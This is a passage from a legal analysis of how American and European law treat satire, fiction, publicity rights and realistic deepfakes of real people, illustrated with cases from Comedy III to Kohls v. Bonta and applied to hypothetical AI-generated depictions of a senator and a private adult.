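American courts would probably protect a story about the senator's bribe if readers could clearly see that it was fiction. But labeling it fiction might not be enough, as it wasn't for *Touching*, which was openly a novel. The defendants in *Pring*, *New Times* and Khodorkovskaya's suit over the play *Kleptocracy* could all point to absurd events, while a sober story about a real senator, a real committee and a real donor might contain none. A text model could make the story safer by making the invention clear in the plot and narration, so that readers could still recognize it as fiction if someone removed the label. The senator could make little use of *Esra*, since taking a bribe is far from the intimate sphere.

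The news-style item about the senator has none of these protections, and its made-up quotation could include a confession. A refusal policy that blocked the photorealistic picture but allowed this text would be hard to justify, especially since experiments have found only a modest difference in how much people believe video and text.

The private adult has a much stronger complaint about the marked story than the senator does. American libel law may offer no remedy if no reader would take the sexual scene as fact, which is why Sobel can compare openly fake images with lawful written fantasies. Under *Esra*, a story that names the person and describes sex would need a great deal of fictionalisation to be lawful. The comparison with *Esra* is closest when the user is a former partner writing from experience, and weaker when a stranger writes an obvious fantasy, because readers would have less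 reason to wonder whether it happened. A rule that restricted fiction only about public figures would not protect the private adult.

These legal tests also apply mainly to publication. A story can be libel only if someone other than its writer and subject reads it, though one such reader is enough. The order in *Esra* stopped the publisher from distributing and advertising the book. A model that refuses to write the story acts earlier than either court would. Refusing that early is easier to defend for a sexual story about a named private person, which the user can send to the person's workplace in seconds, than for a satire of the senator.

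A fake local news report that quotes a private adult describing a sexual encounter is worse than a story about the same encounter that is labeled as fiction. Both are equally intimate, but the report presents the encounter as fact and makes the person appear to confirm it. American law generally doesn't require private people to prove actual malice to recover for libel, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and the person's employer may have read the report before the case is decided.

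## How do American courts decide whether a use of someone's likeness is transformative?

The right of publicity lets people control certain uses of their name and likeness, mostly commercial ones. A celebrity can win a right of publicity lawsuit without showing that the work deceived anybody or damaged a reputation, whereas a libel claim depends on whether readers could take a false statement for fact.

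The right of publicity comes from state law, and states define it differently. New York's version covers only advertising and trade, while California's statute protects a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" and applies to products as well as advertisements. In *A Mask that Eats into the Face* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet traces the right to early privacy law. When advertisers began printing photographs of people without permission, judges described the harm mainly as an insult to dignity. As people grew used to selling their images, judges came to describe the harm as lost income.

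The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled directly on the right of publicity only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). A television station had filmed and broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire human cannonball act without his permission. The Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not shield the station. As the law review note *And the Two Shall Become One* (2024) points out, Zacchini wanted payment for the broadcast and did not try to stop it.

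Few later cases involve copying a whole performance. More often, someone sells a drawing, novel or video game about a celebrity, and some buyers want it because of the person in it. If the right of publicity covered all such works, politicians could forbid biographies of themselves or charge for permission to publish them. To avoid that result, courts need a way to decide which works the right covers. California uses the transformative use test, which federal courts have since applied outside the state too.

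### The Three Stooges and the half-worm brothers

Gary Saderup, an artist with more than 25 years' experience drawing celebrities in charcoal, sold lithographs and T-shirts of the Three Stooges, a slapstick act whose members had died. He did not have permission from Comedy III Productions, which owned the rights to the act. A trial court ordered him to pay the company his entire $75,000 profit and $150,000 for its lawyers.

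In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), Justice Stanley Mosk upheld the award for a unanimous California Supreme Court. He rejected the lower courts' view that mass-produced copies of a picture are not protected speech, reasoning that a printed book has no less protection than its manuscript. He then borrowed from copyright's fair use doctrine, which lets people reuse protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts decide whether a use is fair partly by considering whether the new work is "transformative", meaning that it adds new expression or serves a new purpose and does not just replace the original.

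The test depends mainly on whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". The product must have become primarily its maker's own expression, which Mosk specified means expression of something other than the likeness. Mosk agreed with Saderup that every portrait involves creative choices, but held that choices about how best to show the Stooges' faces were not enough.

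Judges also consider whether the literal or the creative elements predominate. Mosk described this as a question more of quantity than of quality. Vulgar additions count as much as refined ones, and a literal depiction may infringe the right even if it is skilfully made.

In close cases, judges can ask whether the work's market value comes mainly from the fame of the person shown. If the value comes mainly from something else, such as the artist's own reputation, the celebrity generally has no claim. If it comes mainly from the celebrity's fame, the maker can still win by showing that the work is transformative.

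Saderup's drawings were literal and conventional, and their value came mainly from the Stooges' fame. Saderup objected that it was senseless to protect mockery while restricting affectionate portraits. Mosk replied that the court was deciding only who could profit from conventional portraits, not which pictures should exist. He added that the right of publicity is essentially economic, so celebrities cannot use it to censor portrayals they dislike. Because Saderup had sold his work, Mosk left open whether a fan who made tribute T-shirts without seeking a profit would be liable. The same question remains open for the many people who use image generators and never sell the results.

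In the California Supreme Court case *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with albinism, sued over a comic book whose villains were named Johnny and Edgar Autumn. The Autumns had the brothers' pale faces and long white hair, but they were half human and half worm, and the hero and his companions shot them dead. The Winters said the comic portrayed them as depraved and subhuman.

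The justices did not find the case difficult. They held that the comic used the Winters only as raw material for cartoon characters in a larger story. Fans who wanted pictures of the brothers would not accept half-worm villains as a substitute, so the comic posed little threat to the market for their likenesses. The Winters argued that the comic was not technically a parody of them and that the publisher had used their fame to sell it, but the justices considered both points irrelevant. They added that judges can often settle such disputes just by looking at the work and, if necessary, comparing it with a real likeness.

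So the respectful drawings infringed the right, but the degrading comic did not. That result would be strange if the law were meant to prevent humiliation rather than protect a market.

### Football games and films

Realistic video games were harder for the courts because they contain a lot of original material but also copy people closely. A music game from Activision let players control digital versions of the rock band No Doubt and make them perform songs the band would never have sung, in fanciful places. The band's contract with Activision did not allow this. In 2011 a California appeals court sided with the band, reasoning that the avatars remained "exact depictions" of the musicians doing what had made them famous, whatever songs they sang.

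In 2006, a California court ruled against the singer Lady Miss Kier, who said the game character Ulala copied her hair, clothes and signature phrases. The court found Ulala transformative enough because she was a space-age reporter in the twenty-fifth century and looked and moved somewhat differently from Kier.

*Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013) was the first federal appeals court decision on the subject. Ryan Hart had played quarterback for Rutgers University. Electronic Arts' game *NCAA Football* included a Rutgers quarterback with Hart's height, weight, jersey number, visor and armband, but not his name. The trial court ruled for the company, but the Third Circuit reversed 2–1. The majority reasoned that the digital Hart played college football, as the real one had, and that the game made money from this realism. They gave the company no credit for original material that did not change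 Hart's likeness.

The game also included an unaltered photograph of Hart in a montage about Rutgers. The same judges held that the photograph passed the test and was protected because the montage gave it additional meaning, even though the computer-drawn figure of him failed.

Judge Ambro, who dissented, accepted the test but thought the majority had applied it to too small a part of the game. Hart was one of thousands of virtual players, and the company had added much creative work of its own around them. Books and films can portray real people realistically for profit, and Ambro saw no reason to give games less protection.

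Later in 2013, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result as the *Hart* majority in a suit by another former college quarterback, Sam Keller. Judge Thomas dissented, pointing out that films such as *Forrest Gump* and *Midnight in Paris* also put real people into invented scenes. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit rejected a false endorsement claim over the company's professional football games. The company lost to Keller because its game was realistic, but in the second case, as Tushnet observes, realism helped it by making the players' likenesses relevant to the game.

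Filmmakers have generally done better. Sergeant Jeffrey Sarver, a US Army bomb disposal specialist, said *The Hurt Locker* had used his life without his consent. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the film was fully protected speech and that the state had not shown a strong enough reason to restrict it. The court did not ask whether the film was transformative. It distinguished Sarver from Zacchini and Keller, who had built up the economic value of their own performances.

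In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), the actress Olivia de Havilland sued over the miniseries *Feud*, which showed her, played by Catherine Zeta-Jones, giving an invented interview. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Dismisses Olivia de Havilland's Claims on Miniseries Feud*, the appeals court reversed the trial judge and dismissed all her claims on First Amendment grounds. It found the portrayal transformative, but said the *Comedy III* test "makes sense when applied to products and merchandise". Tushnet (2018) called this passage "real nonsense". If the test suits only merchandise, judges first have to decide which works are merchandise, even though a T-shirt can carry a political message just as a film can.

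One way to reconcile the cases is that an actor interprets a person, while an avatar copies the person's body. This resembles Kirkpatrick's distinction between depicting someone and simulating them, and it has the same problem, because programmers and illustrators also interpret what they draw. The medium seems to explain the results at least as well, since courts have long regarded films as stories but have been slower to see games that way.

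In March 2026, a California appeals court took a broader view of the work when it rejected the performer Vicky Vox's publicity claim over *Q-Force*, a ten-episode Netflix cartoon. A short scene showed drag queens holding a union meeting in a West Hollywood bar, and one of them allegedly resembled Vox. Ball, Culp and Beldham report in *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* that the character appeared for less than a minute of one episode and in a trailer. The judges considered her part of the setting and thought that little of the series' value came from her resemblance to Vox. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Drag Queen's Right of Publicity Claim Against Netflix's Q-Force Rejected* (2026) calls the decision correct.

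According to the California Court of Appeal's *Hara v. Netflix* (2026), Vox's complaint also said that many people had contacted her, confused and worried about her connection with the show. Her publicity claim failed anyway, because a work can confuse people and still be transformative.

### The rival tests

Some courts have used a rule from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Ginger Rogers had sued over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, whose main characters were two fictional Italian dancers who imitated her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit held that an artist may use a celebrity's name unless it is "wholly unrelated" to the work or the work is "a disguised commercial advertisement". Rogers lost because the names were clearly relevant to the film, even though survey evidence suggested that some people wrongly thought she was involved with it.

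The civil rights activist Rosa Parks sued the hip-hop duo OutKast for naming a song after her. The Sixth Circuit allowed her suit to continue because it thought a reasonable person could conclude that her name had no connection to the lyrics.

The judges in *Hart* rejected the *Rogers* rule because a football player's likeness will always be relevant to a football game. Under that rule, the more closely a company based its game on a player, the better protected it would be. Tushnet replies that the same is true of biographies, and that nobody thinks a biographer should have to make a book less relevant to its subject.

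Missouri courts instead ask whether a product predominantly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity. In *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003), the hockey player Tony Twist sued over the comic *Spawn* because a character who worked for the mob had his name. The comic's creator, a hockey fan, had promoted it at hockey events. Missouri's highest court ruled for Twist even though the character was only a small part of the story, and the damages eventually reached $15 million. The *Hart* judges called this test "subjective at best, arbitrary at worst" because it makes judges act as art critics. Tushnet makes the same complaint about the transformative use test that they adopted.

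These tests partly measure different things. The *Rogers* test came from a case that also involved trademark law, which protects consumers from confusion about who made or endorsed a product. The transformative use test came from copyright, which protects creators from people who appropriate their work. *And the Two Shall Become One* argues that the right of publicity covers both kinds of harm, so courts should use both tests. This "dual harm approach" would at least bring deception into the analysis, but mostly deception about endorsement rather than the kind that makes a viewer think the senator took a bribe.

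### Two Supreme Court decisions in 2023

In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, a case about a dog toy that imitated a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court held that the *Rogers* rule does not protect a company that uses someone else's trademark as a brand for its own goods. The decision limits *Rogers* in trademark law, but it affects publicity claims only where courts have borrowed the rule. *Rogers* still applies to most creative works. Vicky Vox brought a separate claim in federal court that *Q-Force* falsely implied her endorsement, and in July 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied *Rogers* and ruled against her. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Hara v. Netflix, Inc* (2025), the judges found that her likeness was artistically relevant and that its use was not expressly misleading.

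*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* matters more for the transformative use test. Warhol made sixteen works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and his foundation licensed one of them to the magazine publisher Condé Nast. The Supreme Court considered only that licence. The Illusion of More's *New Guidance on "Transformative" Use in AWF v. Goldsmith* reports that seven of the nine justices sided with Goldsmith and held that a use is not transformative just because it has the broad purpose of creating something new. When the new work serves much the same commercial purpose as the original, its maker needs a further justification for copying it.

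This creates a problem for publicity law, because Mosk had cited Warhol's portraits of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley as examples of celebrity pictures that would probably pass his test. If courts applied the new copyright rule to people's likenesses, artists who added a lot of expression might still lose when their pictures served the same purpose as ones the celebrity could license.

Bartholomew (2026), in *Publicity Rights After Warhol*, argues that transformation in publicity law should develop separately from copyright law, so that it keeps its own balance between a property right in one's identity and freedom of speech. *Comedy III* gives him some support. Justice Mosk declined to import fair use as a whole, and said that once a work is transformative, its effect on the market for the celebrity's images is irrelevant. There is also a practical difference, because judges in a copyright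 case can compare the purpose of Warhol's picture with that of Goldsmith's photograph, whereas a person's face is not an earlier work with its own purpose.

A court could still follow the Supreme Court, since Mosk took the concept of transformative use from copyright, but the justices did not settle the matter. Rothman (2024), in *The Absent Prince*, notes that the case implicitly raised a question about Prince's personality rights, but the justices ruled only on Goldsmith's rights in her photograph.

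### Do courts discriminate against pictures?

Bunker and Erickson (2019) think the transformative use test is so confused that it almost certainly discourages lawful speech. Tushnet thinks the decisions are consistently biased against realistic images. A writer can publish an accurate biography of the Three Stooges without permission, but the accuracy of Saderup's drawings of them counted against him. Tushnet argues that Mosk meant visual depictions when he wrote about "literal" ones.

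Tushnet finds the same pattern elsewhere. In 2007 a federal appeals court allowed a fantasy baseball company to use players' names and statistics without their consent. The *Hart* judges distinguished that case by pointing to the digital avatar in the football game. Tushnet objects that this describes a difference between the games without explaining why it should matter. If anything, drawing and animating a player takes more creative work than copying his statistics. In another case, the family of a murdered woman could pursue a publicity claim over photographs of her in a magazine, but not over the accompanying article about her life.

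Tushnet's explanation is that judges confuse a picture with the person in it. During argument in one of the football cases, judges asked whether companies would be free to make Elvis Presley and Sean Connery perform by hologram. She replies that programmers cannot force Elvis to perform, any more than someone can hurt him by mistreating a poster of him. This challenges Kirkpatrick's talk of conscription, although his argument doesn't depend on literal forced labour.

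Tushnet questions several possible reasons for treating images more strictly than words. Pictures may have more impact, but the First Amendment usually lets speakers choose the most effective way to make their point. Photographs may also contain more information, which she thinks is a reason to protect them more, since free speech law generally favours giving people information.

Tushnet questions two possible reasons for giving people more control over pictures of them than over writing about them. The first is that a picture may intrude further on someone's dignity. She answers that public figures have to put up with many insults, including false ones, and that it would be odd to give them more protection against an accurate image of their own face. The second is that a famous face may be more valuable than a famous name. Because someone can benefit from a celebrity's fame without leaving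 the celebrity worse off, she does not think that value alone creates a right to control something, except perhaps in advertising.

Tushnet also considers whether fans buy some pictures as relics, which might make selling them more like selling an object than like speech. But Saderup's lithographs cost $20 when she was writing, and a poster of the Stooges in a similar pose started at $4.99. People who paid the extra $15 presumably cared about the drawing. She concludes that the right of publicity should apply only to advertising and similar commercial speech, with an exception for cases like *Zacchini*, where somebody retransmits a whole performance.

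The best reply to Tushnet is that game avatars are a poor basis for judging deepfakes. Her discussion of harm mostly concerns images that nobody would mistake for a record of what a person actually did. Everyone who played *NCAA Football* knew it was a game, but a convincing fake photograph of a senator taking cash may look like evidence. Tushnet accepts that governments have more room to regulate deceptive speech than honest speech, so her argument does not rule out special treatment for realistic fakes that mislead people, though it suggests that the law should target the deception itself, whatever the medium.

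Another reply, at least for sexual images, is based on dignity. Tushnet's remark about public figures needing thick skins doesn't apply to a private adult who never sought attention. Kadri proposes a framework that would protect free expression while recognising everyone's narrow interests in preventing certain uses of their images. This seems more promising than extending the right of publicity, because it would protect ordinary people as well as celebrities, regardless of the commercial value of their likenesses.

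### AI replicas

Courts have barely begun to apply these tests to generative AI. NeoCortext makes Reface, an app that uses AI to swap faces in pictures and videos. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company on behalf of Californians whose likenesses had appeared in the app. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2023. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), the company had argued that its use was transformative. The judge held that it had not established this as a matter of law, which means only that the argument was too weak to end the case at the start.

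In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued over AI clones of their voices. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 the court let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under state consumer protection law, and said that the case raised "difficult questions, some of first impression". The ruling is more useful to people who can show a broken agreement than to someone whose voice a stranger has cloned from public recordings.

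No appeals court appears to have decided whether a realistic AI replica of a person is transformative, and the older cases could support either answer. If a studio remade *Feud* with a digital replica of de Havilland in place of Zeta-Jones, the series would still be a drama with an original script, which helped FX win. But it would also show an exact depiction of an actress acting, which is close to what No Doubt and Hart complained about. The studio would probably win under Ambro's approach, because de Havilland would be one element of a much larger work, but it might well lose under the *Hart* majority's approach.

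### The senator under the transformative use test

Politicians have a right of publicity, as entertainers do, but California exempts uses in news, public affairs broadcasts and political campaigns. The nearest precedent for the senator is a suit by Manuel Noriega, the former dictator of Panama, over the war game *Call of Duty: Black Ops II*, in which a realistic character based on him committed violent acts. Tushnet thought the reasoning in *Hart* would favour Noriega, since his avatar did roughly what he had been notorious for. In October 2014 a California trial judge considered the whole game, found that Noriega was only part of its raw material, and dismissed the case.

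The table applies the *Comedy III* test to the six depictions of the senator's bribe. "Protected" means protected only against a right-of-publicity claim, so the senator might still be able to sue for libel.

| Depiction | Likely result | Could it mislead its audience? |
|---|---|---|
| News-style text with a made-up quotation | Protected | Yes |
| Story marked as fiction | Protected | No |
| Caricature | Protected | No |
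| Labelled photorealistic image | Uncertain | No |
| The same image, unlabelled | Uncertain | Yes |
| Video with a cloned voice, unlabelled | Uncertain | Yes |

The photorealistic image is hard to classify. Almost everything in it might be the senator's likeness, copied as exactly as the software allows, and such copying counted against Saderup. On the other hand, the bribe is an accusation, which expresses something other than the likeness. The senator is also not famous for taking bribes, whereas Hart was known for playing football. The context may add further meaning. In *Juxtaposition is transformative for RoP purposes, divided court rules*, Tushnet describes a 2017 case in which the comedian Marlon Wayans posted a photograph of an extra from one of his films beside a cartoon character. A divided California court found this transformative, although Wayans took the man's likeness directly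 from a photograph.

If someone posted the picture of the senator as political comment and did not sell it, a publicity claim would probably fail. A claim against someone who sold the same picture on mugs would be more likely to succeed. In the video, the cloned voice makes the likeness more exact, which helps the senator's case, but a longer script gives the video's maker more original expression to cite in defense.

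### Deception, dignity and the private adult

Removing the caption from the photorealistic picture hardly changes the result, because an "AI-generated" label adds little new expression. Yet for somebody worried about false belief, that label may be the most important part of the depiction. The same problem is clearer with the news-style text, which could seriously harm the senator but would be one of the safest depictions under this test.

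When the law measures harm mainly by market value, it can protect private adults poorly. A sexual picture of an unknown person does not get its value from that person's fame, so Mosk's question about economic value would favour the maker, though he obviously designed the question with celebrities in mind. California's statute protecting living people covers those who are not famous, but they may struggle to show a commercial use if an ex-partner made the picture for free and sent it to their friends. Other laws, including newer ones on intimate images and digital replicas, address such cases more directly.

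The problem would be worse if the maker put the private adult's face on a half-human monster, like those in *Winter*, in an elaborate sexual story. This would add a good deal of expression and make the picture a poorer substitute for an ordinary portrait. Both changes would strengthen the maker's defence but do little to ease the distress of the person depicted.

A company that used the test in its refusal policy would also have less information than a judge. The judges in Vox's publicity case could look at all ten episodes of *Q-Force* before deciding that her likeness was a small part of the series. An image generator usually receives a request for one picture, which might become a few seconds of a satirical film or circulate by itself.

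## How does the law protect satire while restricting realistic fakes?

A satirist who wins under the transformative use test has shown only that the subject isn't owed money for the use of their likeness. The subject may still complain of being humiliated or of viewers being misled. Courts usually judge those complaints by whether the audience could tell the satire was made up, which is harder to tell when it looks like a photograph.

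### The Campari parody

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine ran a mock advertisement for the liqueur Campari. It paired a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, with an invented interview in which he described his "first time" as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the magazine printed a line at the bottom of the page telling readers not to take the ad seriously and listed it as fiction in the table of contents.

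Falwell sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him. But the jury awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each defendant.

In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress caused by a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell wanted an exception for outrageous material, but Rehnquist answered that political cartoonists have always tried to hurt their targets, and that jurors allowed to punish outrageousness would probably punish views they disliked.

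The photograph of Falwell was genuine and only the words were invented, so the case doesn't directly settle what happens when the picture itself shows the invented act. The same reasoning would probably protect a photorealistic picture of Falwell in the outhouse, since the scene is preposterous in any medium. The senator's bribe is not preposterous, so *Hustler* offers little protection to someone who posts the unlabelled picture of it, though it would protect the caricature and the story marked as fiction, and probably the labelled picture. It also offers little protection to someone who humiliates the private adult, because Rehnquist limited the rule to public figures and public officials.

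### A face stretched by five per cent

In 2000 a German magazine illustrated an article about Deutsche Telekom's troubles with an image of the company's chairman in a business suit, sitting unconcerned on a huge, crumbling magenta T. The image combined a photograph of his head with somebody else's body. No reader could have mistaken the scene for a real one.

The chairman objected to how the magazine had altered his face in the montage. It had stretched his head by about 5%, and he said it had also made his cheeks fleshier, his skin paler and his neck shorter and thicker, according to BVerfG (2005), an English translation of the resulting decision. The magazine admitted only the stretching, which it said was technically necessary for the montage.

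Two lower courts granted him an injunction. Germany's highest civil court reversed them, reasoning that satire must be judged as a whole and that nobody expects realism from an obvious montage. The Federal Constitutional Court (2005) disagreed and sent the case back.

German courts separate the core message of a satire from its presentation, and judge the presentation more leniently. The core message here was the opinion that the chairman sat enthroned on the company's problems without a care, which the magazine was free to express. But the judges held that the photographed face conveyed a separate factual claim, that the man looked like that. Readers can see the distortion in a drawn caricature and allow for it, but they can't do this with a retouched photograph, and they couldn't tell from the absurd T that anyone had altered the face. The judges concluded that false information of this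 kind does not deserve protection even within satire, regardless of whether the retouching was kindly meant or even flattering.

This is one of the clearest legal reasons to treat photographic images differently from prose and drawings. A columnist who calls the chairman jowly gives an opinion about his face, whereas a retouched photograph appears to show the face itself. The reasoning fits Crippen's finding that people treat a camera image as a record of whoever was in front of the camera.

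This is awkward for image generators, which only approximate a face. Suppose one makes a photorealistic picture of the senator riding a flying pig stuffed with banknotes, with a slightly heavier jaw than the real one. The senator could still complain about the jaw, even though nobody would believe the scene. A caption reading "satire" might not help, since the German magazine's readers already knew they were looking at satire. A caption saying that AI had generated the whole picture, including the face, would be more useful. The complaint could also fail because the change was too small to matter, a possibility that the judges left open in the chairman's case.

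### Photographed heads on painted bodies

In 1998, a Viennese gallery exhibited Otto Mühl's painting *Apocalypse*, which showed 34 people, most of them public figures, in sexual positions. They included Mother Teresa, an Austrian cardinal and several politicians from the right-wing Freedom Party. Mühl had painted the bodies and used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads, with black bars over some of the eyes. One of the politicians, Walter Meischberger, sued the artists' association that ran the gallery. An Austrian appeals court awarded him 20,000 schillings (about €1,450) and banned the association from showing the painting again.

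The association took its case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the association won by four votes to three. The majority treated the painting as caricature, stressing that the bodies were unrealistic and exaggerated and that nobody, including the Austrian government, had suggested that it reflected reality. They also reasoned that Meischberger, as a politician, had to tolerate more criticism than a private person, and that the painting could be a kind of counter-attack because his party had attacked Mühl's work.

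Some of the majority's other reasons were specific to the case. A visitor had already covered the figure of Meischberger with red paint, he was among the least famous people in the picture, and the ban had no limit in time or place. An undamaged, photorealistic version of the scene showing only him would have been much harder to defend.

Judge Loucaides, dissenting, thought an image should be judged by its effect on viewers, whatever the artist meant, and he found no message in this one. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that it was satire but thought it violated Meischberger's dignity. They also thought that using his photograph without consent was a problem in itself, because control of one's own image is part of private life. This is close to Kirkpatrick's view that people have authority over their own faces.

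Spielmann and Jebens relied partly on a 1987 German decision about cartoons that showed a well-known politician as a pig copulating with another pig in judge's robes. The German court accepted that the cartoons were art but held that they stripped him of his dignity. The cartoons could not have misled anyone, so in Germany a caricature of a politician can be unlawful without being realistic if it is sexually degrading enough. In the United States, *Hustler* would almost certainly have protected the same cartoons.

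*Artistic expression*, a guide by the European Court of Human Rights to its case law, still cites the majority's judgment in the Mühl case for the principle that judges must examine any limit on satire with particular care.

### The forged nude

Legislators have to define in advance what they restrict. The U.S. Congress limited the offence in the TAKE IT DOWN Act to intimate visual depictions, so the term "digital forgery" doesn't cover the photorealistic picture of the senator's bribe or a written sexual story about the private adult. It doesn't cover a sexual caricature either, because a reasonable person could tell it apart from an authentic image.

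Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime if the subject did not consent to its publication, had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially, and was harmed or meant to be harmed by it. It is not a crime if the picture shows "a matter of public concern". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 18 months for threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort. Consent to the creation of an image does not count as consent to its publication, a distinction that resembles Benn's argument about consent.

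The Act lists exceptions for police work, medicine, education and good-faith reports of abuse, but none for satire. A satirist would have to rely on the condition about public concern, or on the picture being distinguishable from a real one. The Act also doesn't specify whether a label makes a picture distinguishable. If "AI-generated" runs across a photorealistic nude, the defendant can argue that a reasonable person viewing the picture "as a whole" would know it was fake. A prosecutor can reply that Congress meant how real the image itself looks, apart from any label. The prosecutor's reading would be the better outcome if a private adult's complaint doesn't depend on deception.

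Platforms have had a separate duty since May 2026. The subject of an intimate image can demand its removal by stating in good faith that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, the Congressional Research Service explains. The removal rules do not include the condition about public concern, and a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform with 48 hours to decide therefore has a good reason to remove a satirical nude even when publishing it is not a crime.

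### Labels in Europe

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires disclosure but does not ban anything. Under its first duty, anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity are exempt, so the duty would usually not apply to someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an ex-partner at home.

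If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. A comedy programme might do this in its credits. This lighter rule applies only when the satire is evident, which deadpan satire often isn't. Someone who posts the unlabelled picture of the senator and explains afterwards that it was a joke has probably broken the disclosure rule.

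The second duty is much narrower. It covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty does not cover the story marked as fiction. The news-style report of the bribe needs a label if a website's operator publishes it straight from the model, but not if the operator reads it first and takes responsibility for it, even if the report is entirely false. Libel law would then be the senator's main protection. The drafters evidently expected readers to rely on a responsible editor for text, and gave no such exemption for realistic images.

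The Act's separate duty on AI companies to add machine-readable marks also covers prose. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it watermarks Claude's text. *deepfakes*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Beadon and colleagues on the technology site Techdirt, includes Masnick's objection that Anthropic's method looks broader than the law requires and that the burden will fall mainly on people who use the tools properly.

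The EU's ban on nudification apps, in force since 2 December 2026, works at an earlier stage than either label because it applies to the systems themselves. A caption that a user adds later therefore doesn't protect the company that sold the tool. The ban helps the private adult most, since the harm can begin as soon as somebody has the picture, but it doesn't help the senator, because a depiction of someone taking a bribe isn't sexual.

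### Rights over a replica

In 2025 the Danish government drafted an amendment to copyright law that would ban sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice with the public without that person's consent. It planned to bring the amendment into force on 31 March 2026. This protection would cover everyone, famous or not, and last for 50 years after death. The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests.

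The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in both houses of the US Congress in April 2025, would give individuals a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas. The 2025 text excludes genuine satire, parody, commentary and news, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

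Both texts would cover a labelled picture of the private adult, whether or not anybody believed it, and neither would cover a written story. They differ on satire of the senator. The Danish draft would still protect an unlabelled satirical video of the bribe unless it was dangerous misinformation. The American bill has no such exception to its protection for satire, so a court would have to decide whether a deceptive video is genuine satire at all.

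### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the lawyers who represent him. Elon Musk then reposted it without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, and others, including the satirical website *The Babylon Bee*, soon followed.

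The first law, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, and to label some other content. It excluded satire and parody, but critics feared that platforms would reject anything with a hint of satire to avoid lawsuits, according to Legal Newsline.

AB 2839 applied to the people who made and shared the material. It covered digitally created or altered audio and visual media that showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something that never happened. To be covered, the material had to seem authentic to a reasonable person and be likely to harm the candidate's or official's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satire was allowed only with a notice that it had been manipulated, in type large enough to meet the law's formatting rules. A fake news report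 about the senator, with an invented confession in quotation marks, would have needed no notice because the law didn't cover text.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2839. He agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But he held that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished only fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. For example, a fake video of a senator taking a bribe could have broken the law, but one of the senator refusing a bribe would have been legal.

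A law that discriminates in this way has to use the least restrictive means available, and Mendez thought California had several better options. It could have relied on existing libel and privacy laws, covered only falsehoods about when and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. It could also have encouraged fact-checking, and the challengers' expert pointed to the crowdsourced notes that X attaches to misleading posts. California's expert replied that political deepfakes spread too fast and stick in people's minds. Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that warnings only partly undo a deepfake's effect gives California some support, but it doesn't justify the statute, because the statute also relied on a warning to deal with satire.

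California argued that Kohls wasn't at risk under the law because parody isn't presented as an authentic record, but it had earlier said that a voter might conclude the Harris video was real. Mendez accepted that ordinary people had mistaken the challengers' satire for real footage, and held that the law could cover a convincing parody whether or not it fooled anybody.

He objected to the compulsory notice because it would often have left no room on the screen for the video. He also objected to the state writing words into a comic work, and concluded that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

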